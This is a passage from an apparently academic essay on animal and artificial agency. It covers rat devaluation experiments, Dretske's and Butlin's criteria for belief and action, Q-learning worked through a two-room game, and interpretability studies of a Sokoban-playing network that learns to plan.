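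This suggests that a habit can override what an animal knows about its action without destroying that knowledge. Bouton reaches a similar conclusion from behaviour, since an unexpected reward or a move to a different cage can make a habitual action goal-directed again. Smith and Graybiel doubt that habits are simple links from stimulus to response. They recorded from the same region while rats ran through a maze for a reward. Its neurons were active throughout the run early in training, but later mainly at the beginning and the end, as if the brain had packaged the run as one unit. They also ran experiments in which they controlled neurons with light, and concluded that brain circuits still monitor a habit while the animal carries it out. "Indicator-response mapping" may therefore be too simple a description even of a habit.

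### Whether the rat believes that pressing brings food

Devaluation changes what the animal wants. Contingency degradation, which Mannella and colleagues also describe, changes what its action does. After a rat has learned to press for pellets, the experimenter starts giving it the same pellets whether or not it presses. One simple way to measure how much pressing matters is

contingency = P(food | press) − P(food | no press)

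Suppose that at first a pellet arrives in 10 per cent of the seconds in which the rat presses and never in the others. The contingency is 0.1 − 0 = 0.1. If the experimenter adds enough free pellets to make food equally likely in the other seconds, the contingency falls to 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. Pellets still follow presses as often as before, and the rat still likes them, but it presses less. It seems to have learned that pressing no longer makes a difference. This evidence is slightly less clear than that from the devaluation test, because free pellets might also reward the rat for doing something else, such as waiting by the food tray.

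Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson combined the two ideas in 1990 into a standard for saying that an animal acts on beliefs and desires, which they restated in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995). The action must result from a belief that it causes a certain outcome and a desire for that outcome, and the belief and desire must interact rationally. In practice, the action has to change when the experimenter changes either what it leads to or how much the animal wants the outcome.

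Some behaviour meets only half of this standard. A hungry rat will go to the place where food usually arrives. Hurley reports that the rat goes there less once the food has made it ill, but keeps going even if the experimenter withholds food every time it approaches. Psychologists call this an omission schedule, and the mice that had to stop pressing to get their drink were also on one.

| | The food becomes unappealing | The action now prevents or delays food |
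|---|---|---|
| Going to where food arrives | Declines at once | Continues |
| Pressing after moderate training | Declines | Declines |
| Pressing after long training | Often continues | Often continues |

Only the second row meets both of Heyes and Dickinson's conditions. Even there, pressing does not always decline as soon as the food has made the rats ill. Hurley describes experiments in which rats immediately avoided the place where the sugar that had made them ill arrived, but kept pressing a lever for it until they had tasted it again. In some sense they already knew that the sugar was bad, but that knowledge did not yet affect their pressing.

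Something similar happens with thirst. Heyes and Dickinson cite experiments in which rats learned to work for food or sugar water while hungry, and the experimenters then made them thirsty instead. The change affected the rats' behaviour only if they had previously had a chance to consume both rewards while thirsty. Without that experience, thirst did not make them work harder for the sugar water.

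This is awkward for Dretske. By his definition, a thirsty rat presumably has a pure desire for sugar water even if it has never drunk any while thirsty. Yet that desire doesn't guide how the rat uses a familiar lever until the rat finds out that sugar water is good when it is thirsty. This is closer to Pober's idea that desire involves a prediction of reward.

### Allen and Bekoff's objection

Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff argued that no experiment of this kind can settle whether an animal has beliefs, because scientists always test a hypothesis together with background assumptions. If a result goes against the hypothesis, they can always give up one of those assumptions instead. Allen and Bekoff also thought the tests took too little account of how animals evolved and live. In one experiment, chicks kept running towards a food bowl although this was not the best way to reach it. They still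 got food about 30 per cent of the time, which Allen and Bekoff suggested might have been enough to sustain a belief that approaching the bowl works.

Heyes and Dickinson accepted the first point and said they had never claimed a single test could be decisive. The thirsty rats show why it can't be, since a researcher who did not know that the rats first needed to drink sugar water while thirsty would wrongly conclude that they had no desire for it. But Heyes and Dickinson also thought that we need some way of rejecting claims that something has beliefs, since otherwise we could attribute beliefs to a sunflower turning towards the sun.

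They answered the suggestion about the chicks with data from a pigeon. The pigeon pecked at a small visual signal because the signal had regularly come before food. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever it pecked. The pecking died out because the signal no longer came before food. Once the pigeon had stopped, food followed the signal again, and the pigeon began pecking again. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. If the pigeon had believed that pecking brought food, getting food without pecking should have weakened that belief, but it made the pigeon start pecking again.

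This reply is convincing about the pigeon, but it doesn't show that every animal that fails the test lacks beliefs. Allen and Bekoff also argued that a state with content, such as a predator's image of its prey or a bee's map of its surroundings, might affect behaviour without any reasoning from means to ends. Heyes and Dickinson asked how we could know that the map means anything to the bee unless it leads to behaviour that makes sense given what the map represents. In an animal's normal surroundings, evolution will have made even a mindless reflex look sensible, so they recommended testing animals where the usual connections no longer hold.

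An analogy from Allen (1995), in *Intentionality*, helps with the rest of the dispute. Early chemists identified gold by its colour, density and hardness, but defining gold by those properties before anyone understood atoms would have been a mistake. Heyes and Dickinson's criteria seem best understood in the same way. They identify clear cases well enough to guide research, and we may later find good reasons to count other cases too.

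### Learning a maze before there is any food in it

In the experiments so far, rats learned about a lever by earning rewards with it. Rats can also learn where things are without any obvious reward. In an experiment that Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik published in 1930, one group of rats found food at the end of a maze every day and made fewer and fewer wrong turns. A second group wandered through the maze for ten days without finding food. On the eleventh day they found food at the end too, and the next day they made about as few wrong turns as the first group.

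Psychologists call this latent learning because the rats' behaviour hardly showed what they had learned until they had a use for it. Shea and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Hugh Blodgett with a similar result. They argue that a system that works only by strengthening rewarded actions would have needed more trials and made wrong turns.

Smith and Graybiel describe another maze, a plus-shaped one, that tests whether a rat has learned where food is or only which way to turn. The rat starts from the south arm and learns to turn right to find food in the east arm. The experimenter then starts it from the north arm. A rat that has learned where the food is will turn left and reach the east arm, but one that has learned only to turn right will end up in the west arm. Trained rats often go to the east arm, but rats with extensive training may still turn right, much as the rats with 500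 rewards kept pressing.

Brain recordings fit the idea that rats consider a route before taking it. Certain cells in the hippocampus are each active when a rat is in a particular place. Shea and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Adam Johnson and David Redish that recorded these cells before a rat chose between two paths. The cells became active in the order the rat would pass their places along one path, then along the other.

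Latent learning is a problem for the idea that a state must gain control of a movement through reward before it can be a belief. When the rats first headed straight for the food, no reward had yet linked their knowledge of most of the maze to the turns they made. Dretske could answer that exploring was itself rewarding. This is plausible, and Mannella and colleagues propose that the brain gives value to new things as well as to food. But novelty would have rewarded the rats for entering any part of the maze they hadn't seen, including the dead ends, so it would not have taught them to avoid those dead ends once there was food elsewhere. Dretske could also say that what the rats learned became a belief only when it began to guide them. In that case it already had a definite content by then, and that content did not come from recruitment.

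### What recruitment does not explain

Two hypothetical rats press a lever for pellets only while a light is on. After the pellets have made both rats ill, the one with moderate training presses less, while the one with long training carries on. Learning has recruited the same indicator of the light, C, in both rats, and C represents the same thing in each. But only the moderately trained rat presses in order to get pellets. So the fact that learning has recruited an indicator does not show whether an animal has beliefs and desires or only a learned response to a sign. This is an inference from the experiments, which were not designed to test Dretske's theory.

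The two rats could be the same rat at different times. With further training, it acquires more of the history that is supposed to make C a belief, but it acts less like an animal with a goal. This may be because recruitment closely resembles what psychologists now regard as habit learning. According to Edward Thorndike's "law of effect", a reward strengthens the link between a situation and the response that produced the reward. Psychologists once hoped that this law would explain all learning by reward. Bouton says it is still a useful account of habits but can't explain why rats stop pressing for a food they no longer want.

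Dretske could reply that he was explaining what C means, and that C can mean the same thing in a habit as in a deliberate action. Someone who has just moved house may drive to her old address out of habit, but she still stops at a red light because she sees that it is red. This is a fair defence of the claim that C is a proto-belief, but it leaves open whether a desire for food helps explain why the rat is pressing now.

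He has a better reply, which appeals to desire and correctly distinguishes the two rats. Illness presumably removes the rat's pure desire for the pellets, because they would no longer reinforce its behaviour. He thinks a belief produces action only together with a desire, so he can say that a rat that keeps pressing without that desire is not acting for a reason, although its training explains why it presses.

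But he then has to explain why the first rat stops pressing when it loses the desire, since it is still hungry and the light is still on. Something in the rat must connect pressing with those particular pellets, and a link from C to a paw movement includes nothing about pellets. C also indicated that a press would bring pellets, but that can't explain the difference, because C indicated the same thing in the rat with the habit.

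Further learned associations might supply the missing connection. De Wit and Dickinson (2009) argue in *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour* that associations can account for belief-desire decision-making. In one of the two mechanisms they describe, the thought of a goal brings to mind an action that has achieved it before. In the other, the thought of a possible action brings its outcome to mind, and the animal then evaluates that outcome. They think the second is particularly important for choosing actions that suit current needs. If they are right, Dretske was justified in looking for the origin of belief and desire in simple learning. But he would need more than an indicator that gains control of a movement. The rat must also have a state that represents the movement's outcome, and that state must be able to affect the rat differently when the outcome changes in value.

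### What a rat that passes may still lack

A rat that passes both tests meets the fourth requirement for belief and desire, since its goal can change while its belief about the lever stays the same. It also seems to make a small inference, because it combines what it learned at the lever with what it learned by being ill. An animal's goal can also be fairly precise. The mice with less training distinguished the flavour they had worked for from another that they liked about as much, so they were not simply pressing for something sweet. But the tests don't show whether such an animal is trying to obtain its reward or to consume it, and the animal has used its knowledge only to press less.

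These experiments also don't show whether the rat's knowledge has the reusable parts that Evans required of thought. Shea and colleagues explain the difference with a Chinese restaurant where customers order by number. When the waiter writes "142", the chef makes one portion of Sichuan beef with rice, but no part of the number stands for beef or for rice. If the waiter wrote the orders in English, the chef could count the portions of beef on the whole list. A rat might similarly have a single state that represents that pressing brings pellets, with no separate part for pressing or for pellets. It could still press less when the pellets became disgusting, if this state was connected in the right way to how much it liked them. Shea and colleagues think there is preliminary evidence that the corresponding system in humans does use concepts, which is one reason a person who has gone off a food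 can also take it off the shopping list and warn a friend about it.

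## An image classifier and a game player under Dretske's conditions

A rat that keeps pressing a lever for pellets it would refuse to eat still meets Dretske's conditions for belief. Butlin argues that a computer program can meet Dretske's conditions for action without ever having pursued anything. His example is AlexNet, an image classifier that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton published in 2012. It sorts photographs into 1,000 categories.

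AlexNet learns to label pandas much as the rat learns to press, so Dretske's theory seems to imply that labelling a picture is an action, which AlexNet performs because it thinks there is a panda. Butlin finds this hard to accept because AlexNet pursues no goal. It has a function that it can perform well or badly, but a heart also has such a function and is not an agent.

Dretske might reply that the three conditions Butlin took from his theory leave out desire. AlexNet has nothing like the rat's pure desire for food. If it gives "panda" a probability of 2 per cent, the training procedure raises that probability, even if the network has never chosen "panda" for any picture. No output has to bring anything about for this to happen. Dretske could therefore say that AlexNet has proto-beliefs about pandas but wants nothing, and so does nothing for a reason. This seems right about AlexNet, but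 it doesn't tell us what a program would need to have a goal. Butlin tries to answer that question by comparing AlexNet with a game-playing program.

### Learning from the score

Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues published the program, DQN (Deep Q-Network), in 2015. It learned to play Atari video games about as well as people do. Its inputs are the pixels on the screen, its outputs are joystick moves, and its reward is the change in score. It learns each game separately and loses its skill at one when it trains on another.

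DQN is trained with points instead of correct answers. Unlike AlexNet's answers, its moves affect what it sees next, so a move that earns no points may be the only way to reach the part of the game with the highest scores.

DQN therefore has to learn the value of a move as well as its reward. Haas (2023), in *The Evaluative Mind*, explains the difference with coffee. Drinking coffee is rewarding and grinding the beans almost certainly isn't, but grinding them has value because it leads to the coffee. In Q-learning, the method DQN uses, Q(s, a) is the learner's estimate of the value of taking action *a* in state *s*. That value is the total reward the learner can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less. DQN's network produces one such estimate for each possible move, and the program picks the move with the highest estimate.

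The learner never observes these values, so it has to work them out from rewards. Haas borrows an illustration from the computer scientist Richard Sutton. A forecaster predicts on Monday that there is a 90 per cent chance of rain on Saturday, and on Tuesday lowers this to 60 per cent. She could wait until Saturday to see how good Monday's forecast was. But Tuesday's forecast rests on more information, so she can already correct what she would predict on a similar Monday. Q-learning also corrects each estimate by means of a slightly later one. After every action, it calculates an error:

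R + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest value of any action available there. The discount factor γ (gamma) makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward one step away counts for nine tenths of its size. The last term is the old estimate. The learner multiplies the error by a learning rate between 0 and 1 and adds the result to the old estimate. The error closely resembles the learning signal in the monkeys that pressed a lever for juice, but here it includes a separate term for the prediction of later reward.

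Suppose a game has two rooms. In the first room, s1, the player can take a coin worth 5 points, which ends the game (action a3), or go through a door to the second room, s2, for no points (a2). In s2, opening a chest earns 10 points and ends the game (a4). Let γ be 0.9 and the learning rate 1, so that each update corrects the full error in the old estimate. All estimates start at 0, and no reward can follow the end of the game.

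| Step | Action | Error | New value of the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Takes the coin (a3 in s1) | 5 + 0 − 0 = 5 | 5 |
| 2 | Goes through the door (a2 in s1) | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Opens the chest (a4 in s2) | 10 + 0 − 0 = 10 | 10 |
| 4 | Plays again and goes through the door (a2 in s1) | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 9 |

The first trip through the door teaches the learner nothing about the door, because it hasn't found the chest yet. The second trip raises the door's value to 9, above the coin's 5, and from then on the learner prefers the door. It had to try the door twice while the coin still had the higher value, which is one reason programmers usually make such learners pick an action at random now and then.

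### What Butlin adds to Dretske's conditions

The learner now goes through the door because of what the door leads to, although the door itself has never earned it a point. Butlin thinks this is what AlexNet lacks. He proposes that something is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. Learning is part of the reason why it responds to different inputs with different outputs.
2. The learning is sensitive to instrumental value. That is, it takes account of how outputs change later inputs, and its function is to increase some kind of feedback, such as reward, over a whole episode.

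AlexNet meets only the first condition. Letting its labels determine which picture came next wouldn't change this. Its training would still compare each label only with the correct one, so it couldn't learn to choose a label to get a particular picture next.

Butlin's conditions also exclude a robot whose programmer has given it an efficient route through a maze. Each turn is useful for what comes later, but the robot hasn't learned anything. More surprisingly, the conditions exclude a program that learns which of several slot machines pays best (a multi-armed bandit problem). The program learns from rewards, but playing one machine doesn't change the choice it faces next, so it has no later effects to exploit.

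By Dretske's definition, the slot-machine program seems to have a pure desire, because choosing a machine becomes more likely when it results in a reward. Dretske's rat is similar, because a single press brings food at once. Butlin can still count the rat as an agent if its way of learning could also pass value back through a longer series of actions. The monkeys' dopamine responses suggest that animals do learn this way. It is a little odd, though, that whether the rat's press is an action should depend on an ability it doesn't need in the cage.

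The sensitivity can be indirect. In Monte Carlo control, a learner plays a game many times, records the total reward that followed each action in each state, and averages the results. It keeps no record of where its actions lead, but the door would still get a high average because the points from the chest would often follow it. Butlin counts this indirect sensitivity as enough for agency.

### A copy that makes the same moves

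Someone who knew how DQN responds to every screen could train a second network to copy it by showing the network each screen, supplying DQN's move as the correct answer, and adjusting the weights as in AlexNet's training. Butlin would deny that the copy was an agent, even if it played exactly as well as DQN. DQN makes its moves because they led to points. Points explain only where the copy's training answers came from, and the copy makes its moves because they matched those answers.

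While both networks are still learning, this difference could affect what they do. If someone emptied the chest, a learner like DQN would eventually go back to taking the coin, whereas the copy would keep using the door until somebody supplied new answers. But engineers often fix a network's weights once it is good enough, and then neither network would change. Butlin still counts the fixed DQN as an agent, because its moves result from the right kind of learning. On his view, two programs that respond identically to every screen can therefore differ in whether they act at all. He also accepts that a "swampman", an exact replica of an adult human that forms by chance in a swamp, would not immediately be an agent. Like Ludwig's person who has existed for five minutes, it has no history of learning.

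He considers the alternative of defining action by what happens inside a system when it chooses, but objects that this makes it hard to distinguish AlexNet from DQN, since neither does much reasoning at that moment. This objection will persuade only people who already think a fixed DQN is an agent and AlexNet isn't. Someone who thinks agency requires reasoning could say that neither is. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) defines an agent as a system whose internal architecture makes it capable of agency. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) more specifically identifies agency with the ability to model what one's possible actions would lead to. By that definition, a learner that has only a value of 9 for the door and a value of 5 for the coin is not an agent.

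### What the learner does when the chest is empty

Suppose the chest is now empty and the learner starts a game in the second room. It opens the chest and gets nothing. The error is 0 + 0 − 10 = −10, so the value of opening the chest falls from 10 to 0. In the next game, the learner starts in the first room again. Finding the chest empty has not changed the door's value, so the learner compares 9 with 5 and goes through the door. The error is then 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 9 = −9, and the door's value falls to 0 as well.

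With a learning rate of 1, a single wasted trip is enough. Real programs use much lower rates. If the rate were 0.1 and the chest's value had already reached 0, each trip would lower the door's value by a tenth, and the learner would make six wasted trips before it preferred the coin.

Q-learning is model-free, meaning that it stores the values of actions but not what they lead to. A model-based learner would have recorded that the door leads to the second room, that the coin is worth 5 and, after finding the chest empty, that the chest is worth nothing. Back in the first room, it would calculate 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 for the door, compare this with 5, and take the coin at once. In this respect, it is like the moderately trained rats, while the Q-learner is like the rats with a habit.

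Butlin describes a model-based program called R-Max, which keeps one table of the state to expect after each action in each state and another of the reward to expect. R-Max looks ahead a fixed number of steps, adds up the expected rewards along every possible sequence of actions, and takes the first action of the sequence with the highest total. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum list reinforcement learning among the frameworks that implement a distinction between beliefs and desires. That distinction is easy to find in R-Max, because the table of expected states can stay the same while the table of rewards changes. It is hard to find in Q-learning, where the single number 9 reflects both where the door leads and how good it is to get there. The Q-learner therefore doesn't meet the fourth requirement, that a goal can change separately from belief.

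This doesn't refute Butlin's account of agency, which he says isn't meant to describe what makes an animal's behaviour goal-directed rather than habitual. His agents have goals in the sense that we can explain their behaviour by its tendency to bring them more reward, and that is also true of creatures that act from habit.

The difference between the two kinds of learner isn't always sharp. DQN used experience replay, which means it stored its past experiences and trained on them again. If the Q-learner remembered going through the door and replayed that memory after finding the chest empty, it would calculate the error of −9 without making another trip. Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, cites a system that had seen the word "hat" paired with "dog" and "dog" paired with "key", and learned through replay that "hat" goes with "key".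 Replay can therefore give a learner some of the abilities that a model would. But the learner has to replay the right memory after the discovery and before the choice, and replay can't change a network with fixed weights.

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, holds that reinforcement learning systems meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those which search forward with a model are capable of something more demanding, which we may reasonably call acting for reasons. The empty chest helps to explain why. The model-based learner took the coin because the door leads to a room where there is nothing to gain, and it used information about both where the door leads and what is there when it chose. The Q-learner used no information about a chest when it chose the door. Saying that it went through because the door leads to a chest with 10 points in it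 describes only how the number 9 arose.

This would not trouble Dretske, because he thinks reasons are structuring causes, and the chest helped shape the Q-learner. But then the learner has the same reason for using the door after finding the chest empty as it had before. A person who learns that a chest is empty normally loses their reason for going to it.

### Inference that works on any content

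To recompute the value of the door, a learner needs a way of calculating that works whatever is behind the door. Shea distinguishes "content-specific" from "non-content-specific" computation. A step in a computation is content-specific if it tends to give correct results only because of what its particular inputs and outputs represent. An image classifier, for example, connects one range of patterns with the label "train" and another with "cherry". The connection for trains works because those patterns usually come from pictures of trains, and it doesn't help the classifier recognize cherries.

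Suppose you know that all sparrows fly and that Abe is a sparrow, and you conclude that Abe flies. This is general-purpose inference, because the same step would work for any animal and any ability. The man who concluded from the baker's shutters that the bank would be closed could reason the same way about the post office.

Shea's claim is about patterns of activation and what they represent. At a lower level, every neural network performs the same kind of arithmetic on all its inputs. But training gives a basic network a large collection of separate responses. As a result, training it to do something new can destroy what it learned before, and networks that learn by reinforcement tend to keep responding the same way when the values of outcomes change, like the learner that kept using the door.

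Using information about the past is harder still. Whether to turn left at a lone pine might depend on whether you saw nearly ripe fruit somewhere else several days ago. A system that relied only on ready-made responses would need one for every series of observations it might have made, and the number of possible series grows exponentially with their length. Storing the observation about the fruit and using it when it becomes relevant takes far fewer resources.

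Content-specific steps are faster. A network can produce a learned response almost at once, whereas searching through possible futures takes time, and the number of branches soon becomes enormous. Shea thinks that human thought benefits from having both, and that concepts connect the two, an idea he develops in a later book, *Concepts at the Interface*. The concept of a sparrow, for instance, lets you recognise the bird at a glance and also reason about Abe.

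Model-free learners can also use general-purpose inference, as one of Shea's examples shows. Some networks have an added memory that stores each situation they encounter and the total reward that followed it. To choose an action in a new situation, the system finds similar situations in its memory and averages the rewards that followed the action there, giving more weight to the most similar ones. This procedure is non-content-specific because it works the same way for every situation. But in the game with two rooms, the memory of going through the door would contain the total of 9, and starting in the second room and finding the chest empty wouldn't change that total, so the system would still go through the door, as the Q-learner did. To choose the coin, it would need to apply its general procedure to separate records of where the door leads and what the chest now contains.

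### Whether the Q-learner can intend anything

Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that a system can have a purpose without planning. They compare model-free learners to the fast, effortless thinking that produces most everyday behaviour, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1. Once trained, a model-free learner just looks up what to do in its present situation. People also do many things without deliberating, and we still say that they do them intentionally. Ashton and Franklin warn, however, that psychologists disagree about whether the mind really has separate fast and slow systems.

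Ashton and Franklin care about this for a legal reason. Competition law often forbids conduct whose purpose is to drive other companies out of business, and most definitions of fraud involve an intention to deceive. If no algorithm could have intentions, such laws would be unenforceable against algorithms. They use the legal philosopher Antony Duff's definition, on which someone acts with the intention of bringing about an outcome if they want it, believe the action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. The definition doesn't mention planning. Ashton and Franklin think a learner rewarded for an outcome could plausibly count as wanting it.

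They are right that intentional action doesn't require planning at the time. But the Q-learner seems to fail Duff's second condition. If the door had just given 9 points and ended the game, the learner would have stored the same number for it. Nothing in the learner distinguishes that case from the one with the chest, so it is hard to credit the learner with a belief that the door leads to a chest.

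The comparison with human habits also has a weakness. Ashton and Franklin rely on the philosopher Markus Schlosser, who thinks habitual actions can be intentional only if the person consciously formed a relevant intention at some point. Someone who drives to work without thinking about the route once decided to go there. The Q-learner never formed such an intention, because its first trips through the door were random.

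### Language models that learn from long tasks

In 2022, Butlin also denied that large language models such as GPT-3 were agents. His argument concerned models trained only to predict the next word of existing texts. In that training, the model's prediction doesn't affect the text that comes next, so the model can't learn to choose a word for what it makes possible later. When people use the model to write, each word it produces becomes part of its input, so planning ahead would be useful, but its training never rewarded that. Butlin added that a model might learn to take into account how a sentence could continue, and still not be an agent if it did so only to predict the next word more accurately.

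Even then, some developers were training language models further by reinforcement. Butlin mentioned InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained further using people's judgements of its responses. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of lecture slides, summarises what he has argued since. He counts chatbots trained this way as agents, with the reservation that the training rewards responses to single prompts and not whole conversations. He treats chatbots without this training as borderline cases, because they may still learn something from the text of the conversation.

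That reservation doesn't apply to models that developers now train on long tasks. Suppose a model has to repair a computer program and gets a reward only if the program passes its tests at the end. The model reads files, changes some of the code and runs it. Opening a file earns no reward, just as going through the door earned none, but the file's contents become part of the model's next input. If the training procedure makes everything the model did in successful attempts more likely, the model will tend to open the right files because of what opening them led to. Like Monte Carlo control, which Butlin accepts as sufficient, the procedure doesn't need to record where each action leads. His condition therefore implies that such a model is an agent and remains one after its developer has fixed its weights.

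A model can meet the condition without using files or tools. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, calls reinforcement learning the basis for agency in artificial systems and gives a riddle as an example. Julia has two sisters and one brother, Martin. How many sisters does Martin have? The model first writes that there must be three girls in total. If training rewards only the final answer, that sentence is valuable because it helps the model get the answer right, much as grinding the beans is valuable because it leads to coffee.

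Language models still learn much from predicting text, so not everything they produce is an action in Butlin's sense. He thinks a system becomes an agent gradually, as the right kind of learning explains more of its outputs. For example, reinforcement may explain much of a model's tendency to run the tests before it finishes, but almost none of its spelling.

Developers also train smaller models to reproduce the outputs of larger ones. A smaller model that has learned only by imitation is in the same position as the copy of DQN, so the 2022 condition implies that it isn't an agent. This is hard to accept if the model can spend an hour repairing a program and try a different approach whenever a test fails. Butlin's later criterion, as the slides report it, may avoid the problem. It requires that sensitivity to instrumental value can explain a system's outputs. A system is sensitive in this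 sense if it responds to information about its goals by changing itself in ways that make it more likely to achieve them. A model that adapts to a failed test during a task might meet this criterion however it was trained.

Agency in Butlin's sense doesn't require much, since the learner in the two rooms has it with only three stored numbers. According to the slides, he requires more for desire. The process that selects actions must be subject to a standard of whether they serve the system's objectives, and the system's desires must arise and change in ways that tend to make them coherent. Training by reward doesn't guarantee either. Butlin points out in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* that a reward in model-free training changes a simple network's weights only after the network has processed its input, so the reward doesn't affect how the network processes that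 input. A network can therefore learn from rewards without representing them. We have to look at what a trained network has learned to compute to find out whether it would take the coin once it knew that the chest was empty, because some networks learn to plan without being given a model of the environment.

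## Networks that learn to plan without being built to

The best-studied network of this kind plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player walks around a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. A player that looked only one move ahead would soon get stuck.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a network on the puzzle by model-free reinforcement learning. The network earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target, and lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step. Nobody gave it a model of the game or a procedure for searching ahead. Its design, called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), has a memory shaped like the board. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers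 for every square and updates them from the numbers for that square and its neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the board. Before each move, the network runs through its layers three times, in passes called ticks, and its memory carries over from one move to the next.

After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99 per cent of levels it had never seen. An earlier design with a built-in component for simulating the future solved 84 per cent. The network had trained on levels with four boxes but did only 3.5 per cent worse on levels with seven. When the researchers made it stand still for a few steps at the start of a level, it solved about 5 per cent more of the harder levels, as if it had used the time to think. Guez and colleagues counted such behaviour as evidence of planning, whatever the network's internal mechanism. A sceptic could reply that a large enough set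 of indicator-response mappings might behave the same way.

### Reading future moves from the activations

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked inside a network of this design. In their view, a system plans if it forms sequences of possible actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. They guessed that such a network would store two things about each square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either could also be "never".

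To test this, they recorded the network's activations while it played 3,000 levels. They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that mostly just add up weighted activations, to predict the two answers for a square from the 32 numbers that one layer held for it. These probes did far better than similar ones given the picture of the board instead, so they weren't just computing the moves from the board. Giving a probe the numbers for neighbouring squares as well helped little. The network apparently stored what would happen on a square in the part of its memory corresponding to that square.

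When Bush and colleagues drew the predicted pushes as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed paths from boxes to targets, and the paths changed from tick to tick. In one level, a box's path at first led down through a corridor to the nearest target. This was the shortest route, but it was impossible because the box would have blocked the corridor, so the player could not have got behind it to push it sideways. A few ticks later, the path followed a longer route. In another level, the paths of two boxes at first led to the same target. One of the boxes could not reach any other target, and after a few ticks the other box's path led elsewhere.

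The researchers designed these levels by hand to make the plans easy to see, so the levels don't show how often such revisions happen. But a test over 1,000 episodes supported the same conclusion. The researchers made the network wait five steps before moving, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and the decoded plan predicted its later actions more and more accurately.

Activity that predicts a move might not help cause it, so Bush and colleagues altered the plan. They made levels with a short route and a long one, and the network normally took the short one. They then added the pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the right direction to the start of the long route. When they altered the player's own route this way in the third layer, the network took the long route in 98.8 per cent of cases, compared with 27.8 per cent when they added random patterns of similar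 size. When they altered the route of a box, the figures were 80.6 and 4.1 per cent. Although they had marked only the start of the long route, in their examples the network filled in the rest of the plan. This is good evidence that the decoded plan guides what the network does.

### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in another network of the same design. They didn't need probes, because single channels represented the plan. Each layer holds 32 numbers for every square, and a channel is one of those numbers across the whole board. If a "push right" channel is active at a certain square, a box on that square will probably go right. Of the 96 channels in the three layers, they classed 59 as path channels. When they erased what these channels had stored from earlier steps, the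 solve rate dropped by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent, compared with 41.3 per cent for 37 path channels chosen at random.

Suppose a box stands a few squares to the left of a target, with open floor between them. The weights that process the picture activate the "push right" channel near both the box and the target. Other weights extend this activity about one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target, until the two pieces meet. Weaker weights pass activity from one direction's channel to another's, so a path can turn a corner but tends to go straight where it can. A wall in the way produces negative values, which the weights that extend a path also carry back along it, erasing the path. When two directions compete for the same square, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

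Some channels hold moves for later. For example, when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, the network keeps the second push in a long-term channel until the first is over.

The researchers used this account to make the network solve a much larger level than any it had trained on. It had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, and on much larger ones its paths faded before they were complete. Multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 enabled it to solve a 40-by-40 level. The researchers also found the main parts of the mechanism in four other networks they had trained from different random starting weights.

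### Which requirements the network meets

Eight of the network's channels mainly represent where the targets, the boxes or the player are on the board, and these fit Dretske's account quite well. Each correlates with something on the board, and training presumably made it influence the moves because of that correlation.

The path channels fit less well. The rat's C correlated with the light before it had any effect on the rat's paw. A path channel correlates with a later push largely because it helps cause that push, so training can't have made use of a correlation that already existed. The channel is more like one of Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representations, since it both predicts that a box will go right and directs the player to push it right. Its content is precise, because it concerns one direction at one square. It can also be false, as when the arrows ran through the blocked corridor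 and predicted a series of pushes that could not happen.

The effect of each state also depends on the others. Activity for "push right" leads to a push only if a box is there and no other direction has stronger activity, and the network can plan to push any of the boxes to the same target, depending on where the walls are. The network also derives new states from old ones. It uses the position of a box to work out the next square on its path, and a wall at the end of a path to rule that path out. Because it uses the same weights on every square, these steps work in positions that never came up in training. But they only concern moving things around a grid, so they are much less general than the inference that took a man from the baker's shutters to the bank.

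Ludwig doubted that rewards could ever give a state a role, as opposed to a link to one movement. The Sokoban network received rewards only for what it did in particular levels, yet it learned a way of combining states that suits levels it has never seen. So rewards can shape a role if the situations are varied enough. But the network's design, which programmers chose, also contributed. When Guez and colleagues trained on only 10,000 levels, the full network solved 6.5 percentage points fewer new levels than familiar ones, while a smaller version with one layer and one tick solved 33.5 points fewer.

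The network seems to fail the fourth requirement, a goal that can change separately from belief. It does respond when the results of its actions change. In the middle of a level, Bush and colleagues added a wall across the network's planned route, and it found another way. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan changed in three of the five examples they show. In this respect the network does better than the Q-learner that kept going through the door after finding the chest empty.

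But suppose the rules changed so that a box on a target now lost points. A person who heard this would stop pushing boxes onto targets. The network receives only the board as input, so once its weights are fixed, it can't detect the change and would still start paths from the targets. Moving a target changes what the network represents about the board, but the rule that boxes should go onto targets appears to be built into the weights and not represented anywhere as something that could be different.

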